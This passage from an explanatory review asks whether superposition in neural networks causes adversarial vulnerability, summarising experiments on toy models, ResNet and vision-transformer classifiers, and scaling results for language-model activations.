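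Varying the sparsity also changes the data, so it does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, whether training a model to be robust reduces superposition. They used *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from deliberately altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension. In one example, the average overlap between directions was half as large. These models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the directions probably matters as well as their number.

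Gorton and Lewis then studied a realistic network, the image classifier ResNet18. They had no way to change its superposition directly, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation. But reconstruction also gets easier when activations vary in fewer directions, and adversarial training might have this effect without changing how much the features overlap.

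### Predicting which changes succeed

If interference causes adversarial examples, the overlaps between directions should predict which changes cause errors. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in 2025). Their small network compressed evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then had to identify the class with the most evidence. The researchers could recompute the right answer after any change, so they could tell whether the network had made an error or the change had altered the right answer.

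Researchers derived the most damaging change from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the changes found by a standard search. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was 0 for random directions.

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and overlaps can explain this too. If the class directions of two networks differ only by a rotation, the dot products between those directions are the same in both, so the same input change is the most damaging for both. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the classes' inputs were correlated in the training data. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of adversarial examples transferred. When the correlations forced every network into nearly the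 same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. A wider network also has more capacity, so the researchers ran a second test with the width fixed at two dimensions. Accuracy on adversarially changed inputs was 99 per cent with two classes, 76 per cent with four and 11 per cent with eight. Adding classes also makes the task harder, so this test is not a perfect control either. The most specific evidence comes from networks in which the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Adversarial changes between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

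Together, these controls are strong evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples in small networks. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples, only that it is sufficient.

Their results for image classifiers are more mixed. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an adversarial change's side effects on the other classes. For example, a change that made the model mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

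But widening the layer from two dimensions to ten barely improved the classifier's accuracy on adversarially changed images, which rose from 12 to 14 per cent. Its accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, rose from 50 to 77 per cent, in line with its accuracy on clean images. Stevinson and colleagues take the different trends as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity. The figures also imply that interference in the last layer is not the main reason this classifier is vulnerable. Interference in earlier layers might be, but the study did not test this.

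### Robust networks with more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, though it should if superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

They estimated the number of features with a sparse autoencoder. If pᵢ is entry i's share of the total activation over many inputs, their *effective number of features* is

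e^(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active entries count as 4 features. If one entry has 70 per cent of the activation and three others have 10 per cent each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights.

Bereska and colleagues then trained image classifiers with different strengths of adversarial training. On tasks with two classes, the effective number of features rose, at most doubling. On tasks with ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60 per cent. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the count in the deepest layers rose as much as fourfold. This rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and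 colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist adversarial changes, while one without it has to drop some features.

*Dropout*, which trains a network to withstand damage by switching off random neurons, had a more consistent effect, reducing the effective number of features by up to half. A likely reason is that the network then has to spread each feature over several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.

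These results are evidence against the claim that more superposition always means less robustness, but they do not contradict the experiments on toy models. The effective number of features does not measure how much their directions overlap, and a robust network might store more features but arrange them less harmfully. The count also depends on the sparse autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way. They found a correlation between adversarial training and the number of features, but did not test whether one causes the other.

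### Language models and the dimension mismatch

Nearly all the evidence from deep networks comes from image classifiers, so we don't know how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in language models. The results may not carry over directly, because an attacker can change any pixel of an image by a tiny amount but can change text only by whole tokens. An attacker who controls only the text therefore can't push an activation in an arbitrary direction.

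Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, did study language models, but proposed a different explanation, that the input has far more dimensions than the output. A standard image for a classifier has 150,528 numbers, while the output is often one of only 1,000 classes. With so many ways to change the input and so few possible answers, some small change is likely to lead to a wrong answer. In a language model, Fort could vary the size of both the input and the output. The amount of output Fort could control by changing the activations grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions changed, as this explanation predicts.

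The two explanations are compatible, since an aimed push is √d times as effective as a random one even when all the features are perpendicular. But they make different predictions about wider layers. For a fixed number of features, a wider layer has less interference, so superposition should do less damage. But a wider layer also gives an attacker who can change every coordinate by a small fixed amount more coordinates to change. To find out which effect matters more in a language model, researchers would have to change the overlap between its features without changing its width.
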